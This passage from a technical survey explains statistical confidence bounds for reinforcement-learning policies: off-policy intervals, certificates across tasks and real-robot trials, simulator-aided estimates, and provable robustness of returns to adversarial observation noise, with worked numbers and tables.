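This approach works even if transitions depend on each other in arbitrary ways and nobody recorded the old policies, but the tester has to choose a set of candidates that contains the true q. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot confirm that the set contains it. A log can be enough to rule out every candidate, but q could behave differently in states missing from the log. Without restricting the candidates, the upper bound would be infinite unless the log covered practically every possible starting state.

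In their experiments on a pendulum, a balancing cart and the diabetes simulator, with 500 to 10,000 transitions, the intervals were much narrower than those from importance weighting and always contained the true value. They rarely missed it even at low nominal confidence levels, so they were still wider than necessary. A bootstrap method gave narrower intervals, but on the pendulum its nominal 90% intervals missed the true value in every trial.

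| Method | Bounds | Old policy's probabilities | Fully observed state | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | mean (lower bound) | required | not required | any sample size | weights grow with episode length |
| Chandak and colleagues (UnO) | F, mean, quantiles, CVaR | required | not required | any sample size | weights grow with episode length |
| Dai and colleagues (CoinDICE) | mean | not required | required | large samples | features must describe q |
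| Feng and colleagues | mean | not required | required | any sample size | candidates must include q |

Neither method without episode weights gives a band for F, so neither can replace UnO when the concern is rare bad outcomes. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the whole return distribution with neural networks. According to their analysis, this takes no more data than conventional methods need for the mean. The estimate needs a margin of error before it can serve as a guarantee.

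Other recent work tries to improve the intervals by adding information to the log. *PERRY* (2025) combines real episodes with synthetic ones. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the bootstrap to a model of an environment with finitely many states. The paper describes high-confidence off-policy evaluation as still "relatively underdeveloped" and the bounds from importance weighting as often too conservative.

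## Certifying a policy on environments and tasks it has not met

Suppose a robot runs 1,000 episodes in one warehouse, and the resulting bound guarantees a mean return of at least 0.85. The operator wants to use the same policy in a second warehouse with different shelves, floors and lighting. The guarantee does not cover the second warehouse, because all 1,000 episodes took place in the first.

### What counts as one sample

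In a confidence bound, n is the number of independent draws from the population the claim is about. A claim about the next warehouse is about a population of warehouses, so an operator who has tested a policy in only one warehouse has an n of 1.

| Claim about | One independent sample | Samples in 1,000 episodes from one warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| the next episode in this warehouse | an episode | 1,000 |
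| the mean return in a new warehouse | a warehouse | 1 |
| a single episode in a new warehouse | one episode in a fresh warehouse | 1 |
| the next policy from the same training program | a training run | 1 |

Suppose the operator picked the first warehouse at random and the policy did well there. Even if the policy did badly in 95% of warehouses, the operator would have a 5% chance of picking one where it does well. At 95% confidence, the test therefore shows only that the policy does well in at least 5% of warehouses. After good results in n randomly chosen warehouses, the upper bound on the share where the policy does badly is 1 − δ^(1/n), which is 95% for n = 1 and δ = 0.05. More episodes in the same warehouse do not improve this bound. Good results in 59 randomly chosen warehouses would raise the 5% to 95%, and 299 would raise it to 99%.

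The same applies to averages. Suppose the policy's mean return varies between warehouses with a standard deviation of 0.2, and single returns vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 0.21. With 100 episodes in each of ten warehouses, the overall average has a standard error of 0.064. Running 10,000 episodes in each lowers the standard error only to 0.063. Running one episode in each of 1,000 warehouses would lower it to 0.009.

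A tester with ten warehouses can still get a valid bound on the average over all warehouses by treating each warehouse's average return as a single value. With n = 10, the one-sided DKW half-width is 0.387, compared with 0.039 for 1,000 independent episodes. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the standard bounds can use only one episode from each warehouse if the guarantee is about a single episode in a new warehouse, because episodes in the same warehouse are affected by the same features of that warehouse.

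Environments used for training, like training episodes, do not count as samples. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) found that agents could fail dangerously in new environments after performing perfectly in the training ones, even though both sets came from the same distribution.

### From a bound on each task to a bound over tasks

Schnitzer and colleagues call each environment a task. Tasks can differ in physics, rewards, goals or starting states. The tester draws n tasks at random and runs m episodes in each, so n now counts tasks. The tester aims to show that the policy's mean return reaches a chosen threshold B on a large share of all tasks, including those outside the sample.

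The mean return μᵢ is unknown even on the sampled tasks. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents learning algorithms with probabilistic guarantees for unseen environments, but according to Schnitzer and colleagues, its analysis assumes exact knowledge of the performance on each sampled task. Using estimates instead can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose the required success rate is 80% and the policy's true rate is 75% on every task, so it meets the requirement on none of them. With ten episodes per task, the policy still succeeds at least eight times on about 53% of tasks. A tester who treated the observed rates as exact would conclude that it meets the requirement on about half of all tasks.

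Schnitzer and colleagues therefore start with a lower confidence bound Lᵢ for each task, computed from its m episodes with a failure probability of β:

P(Lᵢ ≤ μᵢ) ≥ 1 − β.

The tester can use Clopper–Pearson for success rates, and Hoeffding, DKW or empirical Bernstein for returns in a known range. Let k be the number of tasks, out of n, whose bound is below the threshold B. The other n − k tasks appear to meet the threshold, but some of their bounds may be false.

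Theorem 5.1 allows for this with a whole number K, the number of those n − k bounds that have to be true. Write Bin(n, p) for the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability p. With its terms rearranged, the theorem's equation is

P( Bin(n − k, 1 − β) < K ) + P( Bin(n, r) ≤ n − K ) = δ/(n + 1).

The tester solves it for r. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's mean return is at least B on at least a fraction 1 − r of all tasks.

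The left-hand side adds up two ways the certificate can go wrong. Fewer than K of the apparently successful tasks may have true bounds, or the sample may contain unusually few of the tasks on which the policy falls short. The right-hand side is δ divided by n + 1 because K can take up to n + 1 values, so the tester can try every K after seeing the data and keep the one with the smallest r. The tester must fix β and B before seeing the data.

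Suppose n = 200, δ = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, and all 200 bounds reach B. The right-hand side is 0.01/201, or about 0.005%. Requiring all 200 bounds to be true (K = 200) would exceed this limit, because the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 2%. K = 199 also exceeds it, because the chance of two or more false bounds can be 0.02%. With K = 198, the chance of three or more false bounds is at most about 0.00013%, which leaves nearly the whole 0.005% for the draw of the tasks. The solution is r = 7.15%, so the certified share of tasks is about 92.8%.

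A direct count gives a tighter result. On a task where the policy falls short of B, Lᵢ reaches B with probability at most β. If the policy meets the threshold on a share S of all tasks, the probability that a random task's bound reaches B is at most S + β(1 − S). The tester can bound this probability from below with Clopper–Pearson and solve for S. When 200 out of 200 bounds reach B, this gives a lower bound of 97.7% on S. Theorem 5.1 gives a looser bound mainly because it divides δ by n + 1 and allows for two false bounds separately.

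The table shows the best possible results at δ = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, when every episode on every task succeeds.

| Tasks n | Episodes per task m | Certified success rate on each task | Certified share of tasks, Theorem 5.1 | Certified share of tasks, direct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 91.2% | 79.9% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 300 | 97.0% | 88.2% | 95.5% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 92.8% | 97.7% |

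Running more episodes per task raises the success rate that the tester can certify on each task, while the share of tasks to which the certificate applies rises with the number of tasks tested. A tester who needs a guarantee for 99% of tasks therefore cannot make up for a shortage of tasks by running more episodes on each one.

The theorem also covers tasks without a fixed end, as long as the observed part of an episode gives a lower limit on its full return. If rewards are discounted by a factor γ and the lowest possible reward per step is known, the tester can compute this limit by subtracting the largest possible future loss from the observed return. For γ = 0.99 and a lowest reward of −1, that loss is about 0.66 after 500 steps.

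### Bridges, cheetahs, walkers and zones

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the certificates in four kinds of environment, with β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01 throughout. They checked the certificates against the true share of successful tasks, which they estimated from ten million episodes per environment.

In BridgeWorld, a small grid world, an agent must cross one of two slippery bridges, and the right one is the longer route. Each task draws a slip probability between 20% and 30% for the left bridge and between 0% and 20% for the right. The researchers compared a policy that always takes the left bridge with one that always takes the right, using 200 tasks and 1,000 episodes per task. The certified share of successful tasks was higher for the right-bridge policy, which is the correct ranking.

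Cheetah and Walker are simulated running and walking bodies with returns between 0 and 1,000. Their tasks vary mass and body size by factors between about 0.37 and 2.7, and the policy observes these factors. In Zones, a robot must visit coloured areas in a given order while avoiding others. Each task has up to three stages, with one or two target areas and up to three forbidden areas per stage.

The certified shares stayed below the reference values in all four environments. Schnitzer and colleagues report that the shares followed those values closely. They averaged each certificate over ten repetitions, too few to confirm a failure rate of 1%, so the confidence level depends on the proof. They describe the certificates as particularly tight where the policy succeeds on most tasks, but Theorem 5.1 cannot certify more than 92.8% of tasks with 200 samples at these settings.

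An appendix compares the bounds for single tasks on Cheetah and Walker. As in the running example, DKW was often the most competitive with few episodes, and empirical Bernstein tended to be tightest with many. For a policy that always returns 900, the empirical Bernstein bound with 100 episodes is 233 points below the average, and the DKW bound is about 200 below. With 1,000 episodes, the gaps are 23 points for empirical Bernstein and a little over 60 for DKW. The small β makes all these gaps larger than they would be at 95% confidence.

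The researchers also compared their episode-based method with an earlier one by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, which builds a model of the environment. The earlier method puts an interval around every unknown transition probability and computes a guarantee that holds for all probabilities within the intervals. It requires a finite number of states and a known list of possible transitions, and it must split the confidence budget among all the transitions. On BridgeWorld, the episode-based certificates were tighter for the same data. On a larger grid, the model-based guarantee became much more conservative, while the episode-based one stayed about as close to the reference as before.

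All of this assumes that the next task comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the step from simulated to real tasks for future work.

### Fifty trials on a real robot

Real-robot evaluations typically use 10 to 60 trials, so even 50 tasks with 100 episodes each is usually impractical. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that researchers often do not report the statistical validity of comparisons with so few trials.

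*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* makes a narrower claim, about a single new setting. Vincent and colleagues run the policy there from random starting conditions and bound the whole distribution of its performance. For a success rate, this reduces to a single lower bound.

In the hardware experiment, a robot had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. Vincent and colleagues placed other objects in view and ran 50 trials in each of two settings:

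| New setting | Successes | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| another red object in view | 4 of 50 | 3.5% |
| other objects, none of them red | 38 of 50 | 64.1% |

A user who requires a 60% success rate could accept the policy in the setting without red objects. With 50 trials, the bound is on average at most 11.8 percentage points below the true rate, whatever that rate is. The independent samples are starting conditions within one setting, so the 38 successes give no guarantee for a different sink or a different collection of objects.

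Simulations showed that it is hard to guess which changes matter. Vincent and colleagues took policies for five manipulation tasks and changed only colours. Changing the object's colour seriously harmed performance on tasks with a can or a square part, but not on lifting a cube. For each task they computed 100 bounds, each from 40 episodes, and checked them against 1,000 further episodes. The nominal 95% bounds held between 90% and 97% of the time. If the true confidence is 95%, the probability that 90 or fewer of 100 bounds hold is about 3%, so one or two such results among ten are not alarming.

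Simulated benchmarks can have the same shortage of episodes. *RoboLab* (2026) runs ten episodes per task and puts the 95% margin for a single task at about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about single tasks, which reduces the margin to about 10 points. The average over all its tasks is much more precise, but it applies to new tasks only if the benchmark's tasks are a random sample from the same population.

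*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, reports that a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 hardware trials and 200 simulated ones per task, policy and condition. The people running the trials do not know which policy is in use, and the order of the policies is random. According to the survey, the team did not derive these numbers from a required precision. The survey also reports that a difference between two policies that takes 80 trials to establish from successes and failures takes only 18 with a continuous score for partial progress.

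Fifty trials may also provide less information than 50 independent samples, because robot trials can be correlated through a shared setup, a shared operator or continuous operation (*Physical AI*, 2026). If a camera is slightly out of place for a whole session, every trial in that session has the same fault. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses earlier results to choose the next test condition, within a limit of 100 trials. This can make better use of the trials, but they are then no longer a simple random sample, so the standard bounds do not apply without adjustment.

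### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulation can stretch a small number of real trials even if the simulator is imperfect, provided the tester measures its errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by running some environments both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. Their method, SureSim, estimates the mean real score as

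(average simulated score over all environments) + (average of real minus simulated score over the paired ones).

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. Badithela and colleagues compute the confidence interval by applying the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas to the combined data. The interval is valid for any sample size, however poor the simulator is.

In the main experiment, researchers took a robot arm that had learned to pick up a toy tomato and put it on a plate, and tested it on other objects. They paired 60 objects with simulated copies and used up to 700 more in simulation only. Each object's real score is an average over five starting positions, so the 60 samples took 300 physical episodes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paired objects averaged 0.246 in the real tests and 0.188 in simulation. The difference, 0.058, is the correction. Adding it to 0.175, the average simulated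 score over all 760 objects, gives an estimate of 0.233.

| Experiment, 60 real samples | Extra simulations | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomato policy on new objects | 700 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| general-purpose policy, four positions | 2,100 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
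| general-purpose policy, three easier positions | 2,100 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, a reduction of 14.4%. By the square-root rule, the original width could then be reached with about 27% fewer trials. For the general-purpose policy at four positions, the benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations. Beyond that point, most of the uncertainty comes from the correction, and only more real trials can reduce it.

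Simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. In the third experiment the policy almost always succeeded, with an average score of 0.983, so the simulator had little variation to predict and its errors only added noise. In the first experiment, the ratio of the two variances suggests that simulation could allow about 48% fewer real trials, given unlimited simulations and large samples. The reduction is smaller when the guarantee must hold for finite samples.

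The guarantee also requires the objects used only in simulation to come from the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and took the simulation-only ones from a public collection, after removing types not found among the real objects. In the second experiment, the simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the simulation-only ones. That difference may be due to chance, but if the simulation-only objects are harder, the estimate is almost 0.05 too low for the population of the real objects, and more simulations cannot correct it.

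A high correlation between simulated and real success rates is weaker evidence than such an interval. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used 200 simulated starting states per policy and obtained much narrower intervals and a steadier correlation. These results support using the simulator to rank policies but do not bound any individual policy's real success rate.

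### When the sample is a training run

A company that retrains its policy every month may want to know how good the next version will be. The policy then varies from one training run to the next, so each complete run counts as only one independent sample, even if the resulting policy is tested on a million episodes.

*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this case. Each run yields one number, the average return over all of training. The method draws the algorithm's settings at random for every run, so the results reflect how hard those settings are to choose. Researchers usually tune the settings first and then report runs with the best ones, which leaves out the effort and luck involved in tuning.

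One evaluation procedure compares algorithms across environments with different reward scales by converting each score into a percentile of another algorithm's scores. It chooses the weights of the environments and reference algorithms by solving a game in which an opponent tries to lower each algorithm's overall score. Performance bound propagation computes confidence intervals that account for all of these steps. It starts with confidence bounds on the distribution function of each set of scores. From these it derives intervals for the average percentiles, then a range of possible weights, and finally the lowest and highest overall score of each algorithm.

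Jordan and colleagues compared 11 algorithms on 15 environments, with 10,000 runs per combination. The 95% intervals separated two algorithms from the rest but did not distinguish the other nine from one another. The best algorithm scored 0.46, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.55. The researchers then repeated a smaller comparison of four algorithms 1,000 times and counted how often the intervals failed and how many of the six pairs could be distinguished. Two of the algorithms performed so similarly that the most that could be distinguished was five pairs (83%).

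| Runs per combination | Distribution-free: failures / pairs separated | Student's t: failures / pairs separated | Bootstrap: failures / pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 11.2% / 11% |
| 100 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2% | 8.4% / 74% |
| 1,000 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 34% | 5.7% / 83% |
| 10,000 | 0% / 33% | 0.3% / 83% | 6.9% / 83% |

The distribution-free intervals never failed, but they detected no differences with 1,000 runs. One reason is that four algorithms in nine environments have 36 distributions. Dividing δ equally among 36 two-sided DKW bands would give each a half-width of 0.60 with ten runs and 0.06 with 1,000. The later steps widen the intervals further. Jordan and colleagues recommend using 1,000 to 10,000 runs with the version based on Student's t, which lacks the finite-sample guarantee.

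Few researchers can afford that many runs of a large model, so approximate intervals are common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the runs within each task, and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of all scores. The interquartile mean is stable with few runs, but it leaves out the worst quarter of the scores, so it cannot show how badly an unlucky training run might turn out.

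*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that approximate confidence intervals can be inaccurate. When one learning algorithm was run ten times on a small navigation problem, the average return was far from the true mean. In that example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for a good estimate of the mean, but other problems may need different numbers. A Bernstein interval did contain the true mean, but such intervals remain very wide even with many runs.

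## Certifying returns when observations are disturbed by an adversary

Test results may not hold in deployment if someone tampers with a camera image or sensor reading to make the policy choose worse actions. Certificates against such tampering rely on the agent adding random noise to its observations. From episodes run with this noise but no tampering, the tester can calculate how low the mean return could fall under any disturbance up to a stated size.

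### The guarantee and its budget

At each step t, the adversary adds a disturbance dₜ to the agent's observation. It may choose dₜ after seeing everything that has happened in the episode so far, but the total must stay within a budget B:

√(‖d₁‖² + ‖d₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where ‖d‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The true state and the rewards follow their usual rules, so the adversary can do harm only by misleading the policy. The tester wants a figure L such that, with 95% confidence, the mean return is at least L for every adversary within the budget.

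For an image of 84 × 84 pixels with values between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 is a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.84. Doing this in 100 frames uses 8.4 of the budget, because the total is the square root of the summed squares. The adversary could also use the whole budget on a few important frames.

Earlier methods certified single actions by showing that a small enough disturbance could not change the policy's choice at a given step. If this holds at every step, the return cannot change either, but a single step without the guarantee can make the certificate for the whole episode useless. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the return directly, which allows some actions to change. In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move matters much less while the ball is far from the paddle.

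### What the added noise guarantees

In policy smoothing, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every component of each observation before the policy uses it. The noise protects the agent because a disturbed observation with noise looks much like an undisturbed one with noise. Suppose that, without an adversary, some event has a probability of at least p, for example that the return exceeds 0.5. With an adversary, its probability is still at least

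Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.9, the guaranteed probability is 78% if B is half of σ, 61% if B equals σ, and 24% if B is twice σ.

For a single observation, the formula follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. The possible noisy observations form a Gaussian cloud, and the disturbance moves its centre by at most B. According to the lemma, among events with original probability p, the one that loses the most probability consists of the points where the moved cloud is thinnest relative to the original. Because the two clouds have equal spread, these are all the points on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the disturbance, so only the noise in that direction matters. The boundary is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original centre, and moving the centre towards it by B leaves a probability of Φ((σΦ⁻¹(p)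 − B)/σ).

Smoothing thus limits how far the return distribution can shift between test and deployment, whereas such a limit is hard to justify for a simulator. When B equals σ, no probability changes by more than 38 percentage points.

Adding more noise allows the certificate to cover an adversary with a larger budget, but it also makes the observations less useful to the policy. The certificate applies only to the policy with noise, so the agent has to keep adding noise in deployment. The adversary may know the noise from earlier steps but not the noise the agent is about to add.

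### Why an adversary that adapts needed a new proof

The single-observation argument assumes that the disturbance moves the whole cloud in one direction. In an episode with two steps, the agent's first action may reveal something about the noise in its first observation, and the adversary can use this to choose the second disturbance. Different parts of the cloud then move in different directions, so the result is no longer Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues therefore had to prove a version of the lemma for this case.

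Random choices do not help the adversary, because at least one of them does as much harm as the average, and the adversary could make that choice every time. The proof then works backwards from the end of the episode. Given everything that has happened up to a late step, the remaining disturbance is fixed and the remaining noise is Gaussian. In the worst case, the loss depends only on the total size of the remaining disturbance, so moving it one step earlier does not change that loss. Repeating this step moves the adversary's whole budget to the first observation, where the formula for a single observation applies.

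The proof shows that no strategy can break the bound, but not that attacking the first observation is the most harmful strategy in a real task. Kumar and colleagues show that the bound is as tight as possible without further assumptions by constructing a one-step game in which an adversary reaches it exactly. The policy in this game earns the reward only if one component of its observation is below a threshold.

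### From noisy episodes to a certified mean

The formula covers one event at a time, but the mean depends on the whole distribution of returns. The band provides the missing link.

1. Run n independent episodes with the noise and without an adversary.
2. Draw U, the upper edge of the DKW band.
3. At every threshold, replace the guaranteed share of higher returns, 1 − U(x), with Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − U(x)) − B/σ).
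4. Integrate from a to b and add a:

L = a + ∫ₐᵇ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − U(x)) − B/σ) dx.

With B = 0, this is Anderson's bound. The shift needs no additional share of δ because it follows mathematically from the band, without a second estimate. If the returns in the running example came from a smoothed policy, the 95% lower bounds on the policy's mean return under attack would be as follows.

| B/σ | 100 episodes | 10,000 episodes, same proportions | F known exactly |
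|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.720 | 0.819 | 0.830 |
| 0.5 | 0.572 | 0.726 | 0.748 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.588 | 0.628 |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.271 | 0.365 |

The shifted band also gives bounds on quantiles and CVaR under attack, though these can be very low. With 10,000 episodes, the lower bound on CVaR for the worst 30% falls from 0.630 without an adversary to 0.130 when B equals σ.

The method comes from image classification. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used Gaussian noise to certify the label a classifier gives an image. A year later, *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* extended this to the classifier's average confidence score, using the steps above with scores in place of returns. Policy smoothing then replaced the single image with a whole episode.

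The 2020 paper also explains why knowing the distribution gives a tighter bound than knowing only the average. A tester who knows only that the average is 0.83 has to allow for a policy that returns 1 in 83% of episodes and 0 in the rest. When B equals σ, the adversary could lower that policy's mean to 0.482, compared with 0.628 for the distribution in the running example. The paper's extreme case is a classifier that always gives a score of 0.55, so no disturbance can lower its average. No finite sample can certify this, though, because the band always allows for a few lower scores, and the shift makes them more frequent.

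### Four environments and a full game of Pong

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four standard tasks, with 10,000 noisy episodes for each certificate and 95% confidence.

| Task | Observation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | four measurements | steps survived, at most 200 |
| Pong, one round | 84 × 84 image | 1 for winning the round, otherwise 0 |
| Freeway, first 250 steps | 84 × 84 image | game score |
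| Mountain Car | position and velocity | 1 for reaching the goal within 999 steps, otherwise 0 |

On Pong and Mountain Car, the mean return is simply the success rate, so one application of the formula is enough.

For CartPole and Pong, the certified mean return of the smoothed policy under any attack was higher than the mean return that an ordinary policy achieved under an actual attack. The smoothed policies also did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the certificates were loose or because the attacks were weak.

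The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has scored 21 goals. The certificate has to allow for an environment in which one disturbance affects every later reward. In Pong, a lost round has little effect on the next one, so an adversary has to attack each round anew. Attacking 25 rounds equally hard makes the total attack five times as large as for one round, because the total size is the square root of the summed squares, but the policy cannot tolerate five times as much noise. An attack of size 0.4σ per round lowers a guaranteed probability of 95% to 89% in a single round. Over all 25 rounds, the same attack has a total size of 2σ and lowers the guaranteed probability to 36%.

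An episode of Freeway took about 1.4 seconds to run on one graphics card, so certification with 10,000 episodes takes just under four hours.

### Clopper–Pearson and DKW on CartPole

CartPole allows a direct comparison of two ways to bound the distribution before the shift. The policy earns a reward of 1 for every step it survives, so the expected reward at step t is the probability of surviving at least t steps. The mean return is the sum of these probabilities over all 200 steps.

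Kumar and colleagues could bound the 200 probabilities jointly with the DKW inequality or separately with Clopper–Pearson. For the separate bounds, they divided δ = 0.05 by 200, so each had a failure probability of 0.00025. Clopper–Pearson produced slightly better certificates.

It has a large advantage at steps that every episode survives. With no failures in 10,000 episodes, the upper limit on the failure probability is 1 − 0.00025^(1/10,000), about 0.08%. The two-sided DKW band, which Kumar and colleagues used, gives 1.36% because its width is the same everywhere. The shift magnifies the difference. When B equals σ, the two limits become 1.6% and 11.3%. (The one-sided band would have been enough here, but it only reduces 11.3% to 10.6%.)

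The advantage shrinks quickly once some episodes have failed:

| Episodes that failed before this step | Clopper–Pearson limit | DKW limit | Clopper–Pearson, B = σ | DKW, B = σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08% | 1.36% | 1.6% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 28.4% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 51.7% | 51.4% | 85.2% | 84.9% |

Once about 18% of episodes have failed, DKW gives the tighter limit, because Clopper–Pearson divides δ by 200. The certified mean adds up all 200 steps, so a large gain from Clopper–Pearson at the early steps adds little if many episodes fail later. Suppose half the episodes end after 40 steps and the others last all 200. When B equals σ, the certified mean is 63.1 steps with Clopper–Pearson and 59.6 with DKW. If no episode failed, the figures would be 196.8 and 177.3. The small gain in the experiment therefore suggests that noise had already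 caused some failures by most of the steps that mattered.

When returns can take too many values to treat each one separately, a band that narrows in the tails, such as the rank-based band of Weine and colleagues, has the same advantage.

### CROP

In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) worked on the same problem at about the same time but set a separate budget for each step. If the adversary can disturb the observation by up to e at each of H steps, its total budget is e√H. Over 250 steps, that is almost 16 times the budget for one step.

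Their lower bound on the mean subtracts a margin that grows in proportion to the budget:

average return − (b − a) · √(2/π) · e√H/σ.

When the total budget equals σ, the margin is 80% of the range. In the running example, this would lower the mean from 0.83 to 0.03, even if F were known exactly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is usually loose.

Their bound on quantiles is much tighter. Under attack, the p-quantile is no lower than the undisturbed quantile at

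p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − e√H/σ).

For the median and a total budget of σ, p′ is 15.9%. With 1,000 episodes in the proportions of the running example, the lower bound on the median under attack is 0.9, so the attack does not lower the bound. The bound is less helpful for low quantiles, because to bound the 10% quantile, the tester needs the 1.1% quantile of the undisturbed returns.

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) write in *ReCePS* that CROP covers only adversaries that do not adapt. But Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same quantile formula with B = e√H, so this bound also holds against adaptive adversaries.

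CROP's third bound applies to single episodes in deterministic environments. At each state, the method averages the estimated value of every action over the noise and finds the actions that a disturbance of size e could make the policy choose. It then follows every possible sequence of these actions and takes the lowest return as the bound. The number of sequences can grow very quickly with e. Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods this way. On Freeway, the bound equalled the return under an actual attack over a wide range of disturbance sizes, so no tighter bound was possible there. On Pong, it was above zero only for small disturbances and little noise.

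### Certificates from optimisation

ReCePS assumes the adversary changes the probabilities of the noisy episodes. The budget limits the divergence, a single number that measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The tester then looks for the lowest mean return that any change within this limit could produce, which reduces to choosing two numbers. Mu and colleagues choose them using 1,000 episodes, then compute the certificate from 10,000 fresh ones with Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence.

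The method covers other kinds of attack when it uses other divergences. One version limits the sum of the absolute changes to the observations. Another limits the number of actions an adversary can replace, a kind of attack that policy smoothing does not address.

Mu and colleagues argue that their bound is always at least as tight as the one from the distribution function F. In their experiments, it was tighter at larger budgets, especially on Freeway, and the advantage shrank as the noise increased. But if F is known exactly, their bound can at best match the one from F. For any F, there is a one-step game in which an adversary lowers the mean exactly to that bound, so a valid method that uses only F cannot certify more. The measured advantage must therefore come from how the two methods handle a finite sample.

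One condition in the optimisation has to hold for the lowest possible return, but the algorithm, as printed, imposes it only on the sampled returns. If the sample does not include the worst returns, the certificate can be too high, as with any bound whose range comes from the data.

### Training for a higher certificate

In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) try to train policies that achieve higher certificates, using the DKW band and the shift through Φ unchanged. They observe that the certified return drops quickly to zero as the budget grows, and that training with noise does not directly optimize the certificate. During training, they also reward the policy for a large gap between the estimated values of its best and second-best actions, so that a disturbance is less likely to change its choice. This made the value estimates unstable, so a second network learns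 the values in the usual way and the policy imitates its choices. The certified mean return was up to twice as high as with earlier training methods.

In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) extend ReCePS from the mean to entropic risk, which gives more weight to bad episodes. They trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion on CartPole, a simulated moon landing and a machine replacement problem. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, even for the ordinary mean, and helped most at large budgets. Too much risk aversion made the policies overly cautious and lowered the bounds. A tester who reports only the policy with the highest certified bound needs the usual correction for choosing among several policies.

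For the moon-landing task, Li and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.05 and budgets of up to 1, which is 20 times σ. Even if a policy succeeded in all 10,000 test episodes, its guaranteed success rate would be about 6% at a budget of 0.25 and practically zero at a budget of 1.

These certificates all assume that the adversary acts after training. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead bounds the expected return when someone has altered the training data.

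## Bounding reward distributions while the agent is still learning

The methods described so far fix the policy before testing it and compute the confidence bound at the end. An agent that is still learning keeps a confidence band around the reward distribution of each action in each state, updates the bands as it receives rewards, and uses them to choose its next action.

### A band for every state and action

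The can-collecting robot has five combinations of state and action, two with a high battery and three with a low one. After N visits to one combination it has N rewards, from which it can draw F̂ and a DKW band. If M such bands all have to hold together, each gets a failure probability of δ/M, and the half-width is

ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2N) ).

M is much larger than five, because the robot redraws its bands throughout learning and N depends on the rewards it happens to receive. If the first few searches go badly, the robot may stop searching, and N stays small because the rewards were low. To allow for this, we can treat each combination's rewards as a long list of independent draws, fixed in advance, and suppose that the robot reads the next entry at every visit. For any given N, the first N entries give an ordinary DKW band. In 100 shifts of eight periods, N can take any value up to 800,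 so dividing δ among 5 × 800 = 4,000 bands covers every band the robot could draw.

| Visits N | ε for a single band | ε for all 4,000 bands |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.429 | 0.774 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.245 |
| 400 | 0.068 | 0.122 |

The bands are only 1.8 times as wide as a single one.

### Optimism about a risk measure

A learner that always chose the action that currently looks best could abandon a good action after an unlucky start and never collect the data to correct its mistake. The usual remedy, called optimism, is to act as if the most favourable distribution in each band were the true one. Actions with few visits look attractive because their bands are wide, so the learner tries them and their bands narrow.

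The most favourable distribution lies along the lower edge of the band. It is the mirror image of the one behind Anderson's bound, with the worst share ε of the rewards moved up to the highest possible reward b. For CVaR, this means ignoring the worst share ε of the observed rewards and averaging over the next share t:

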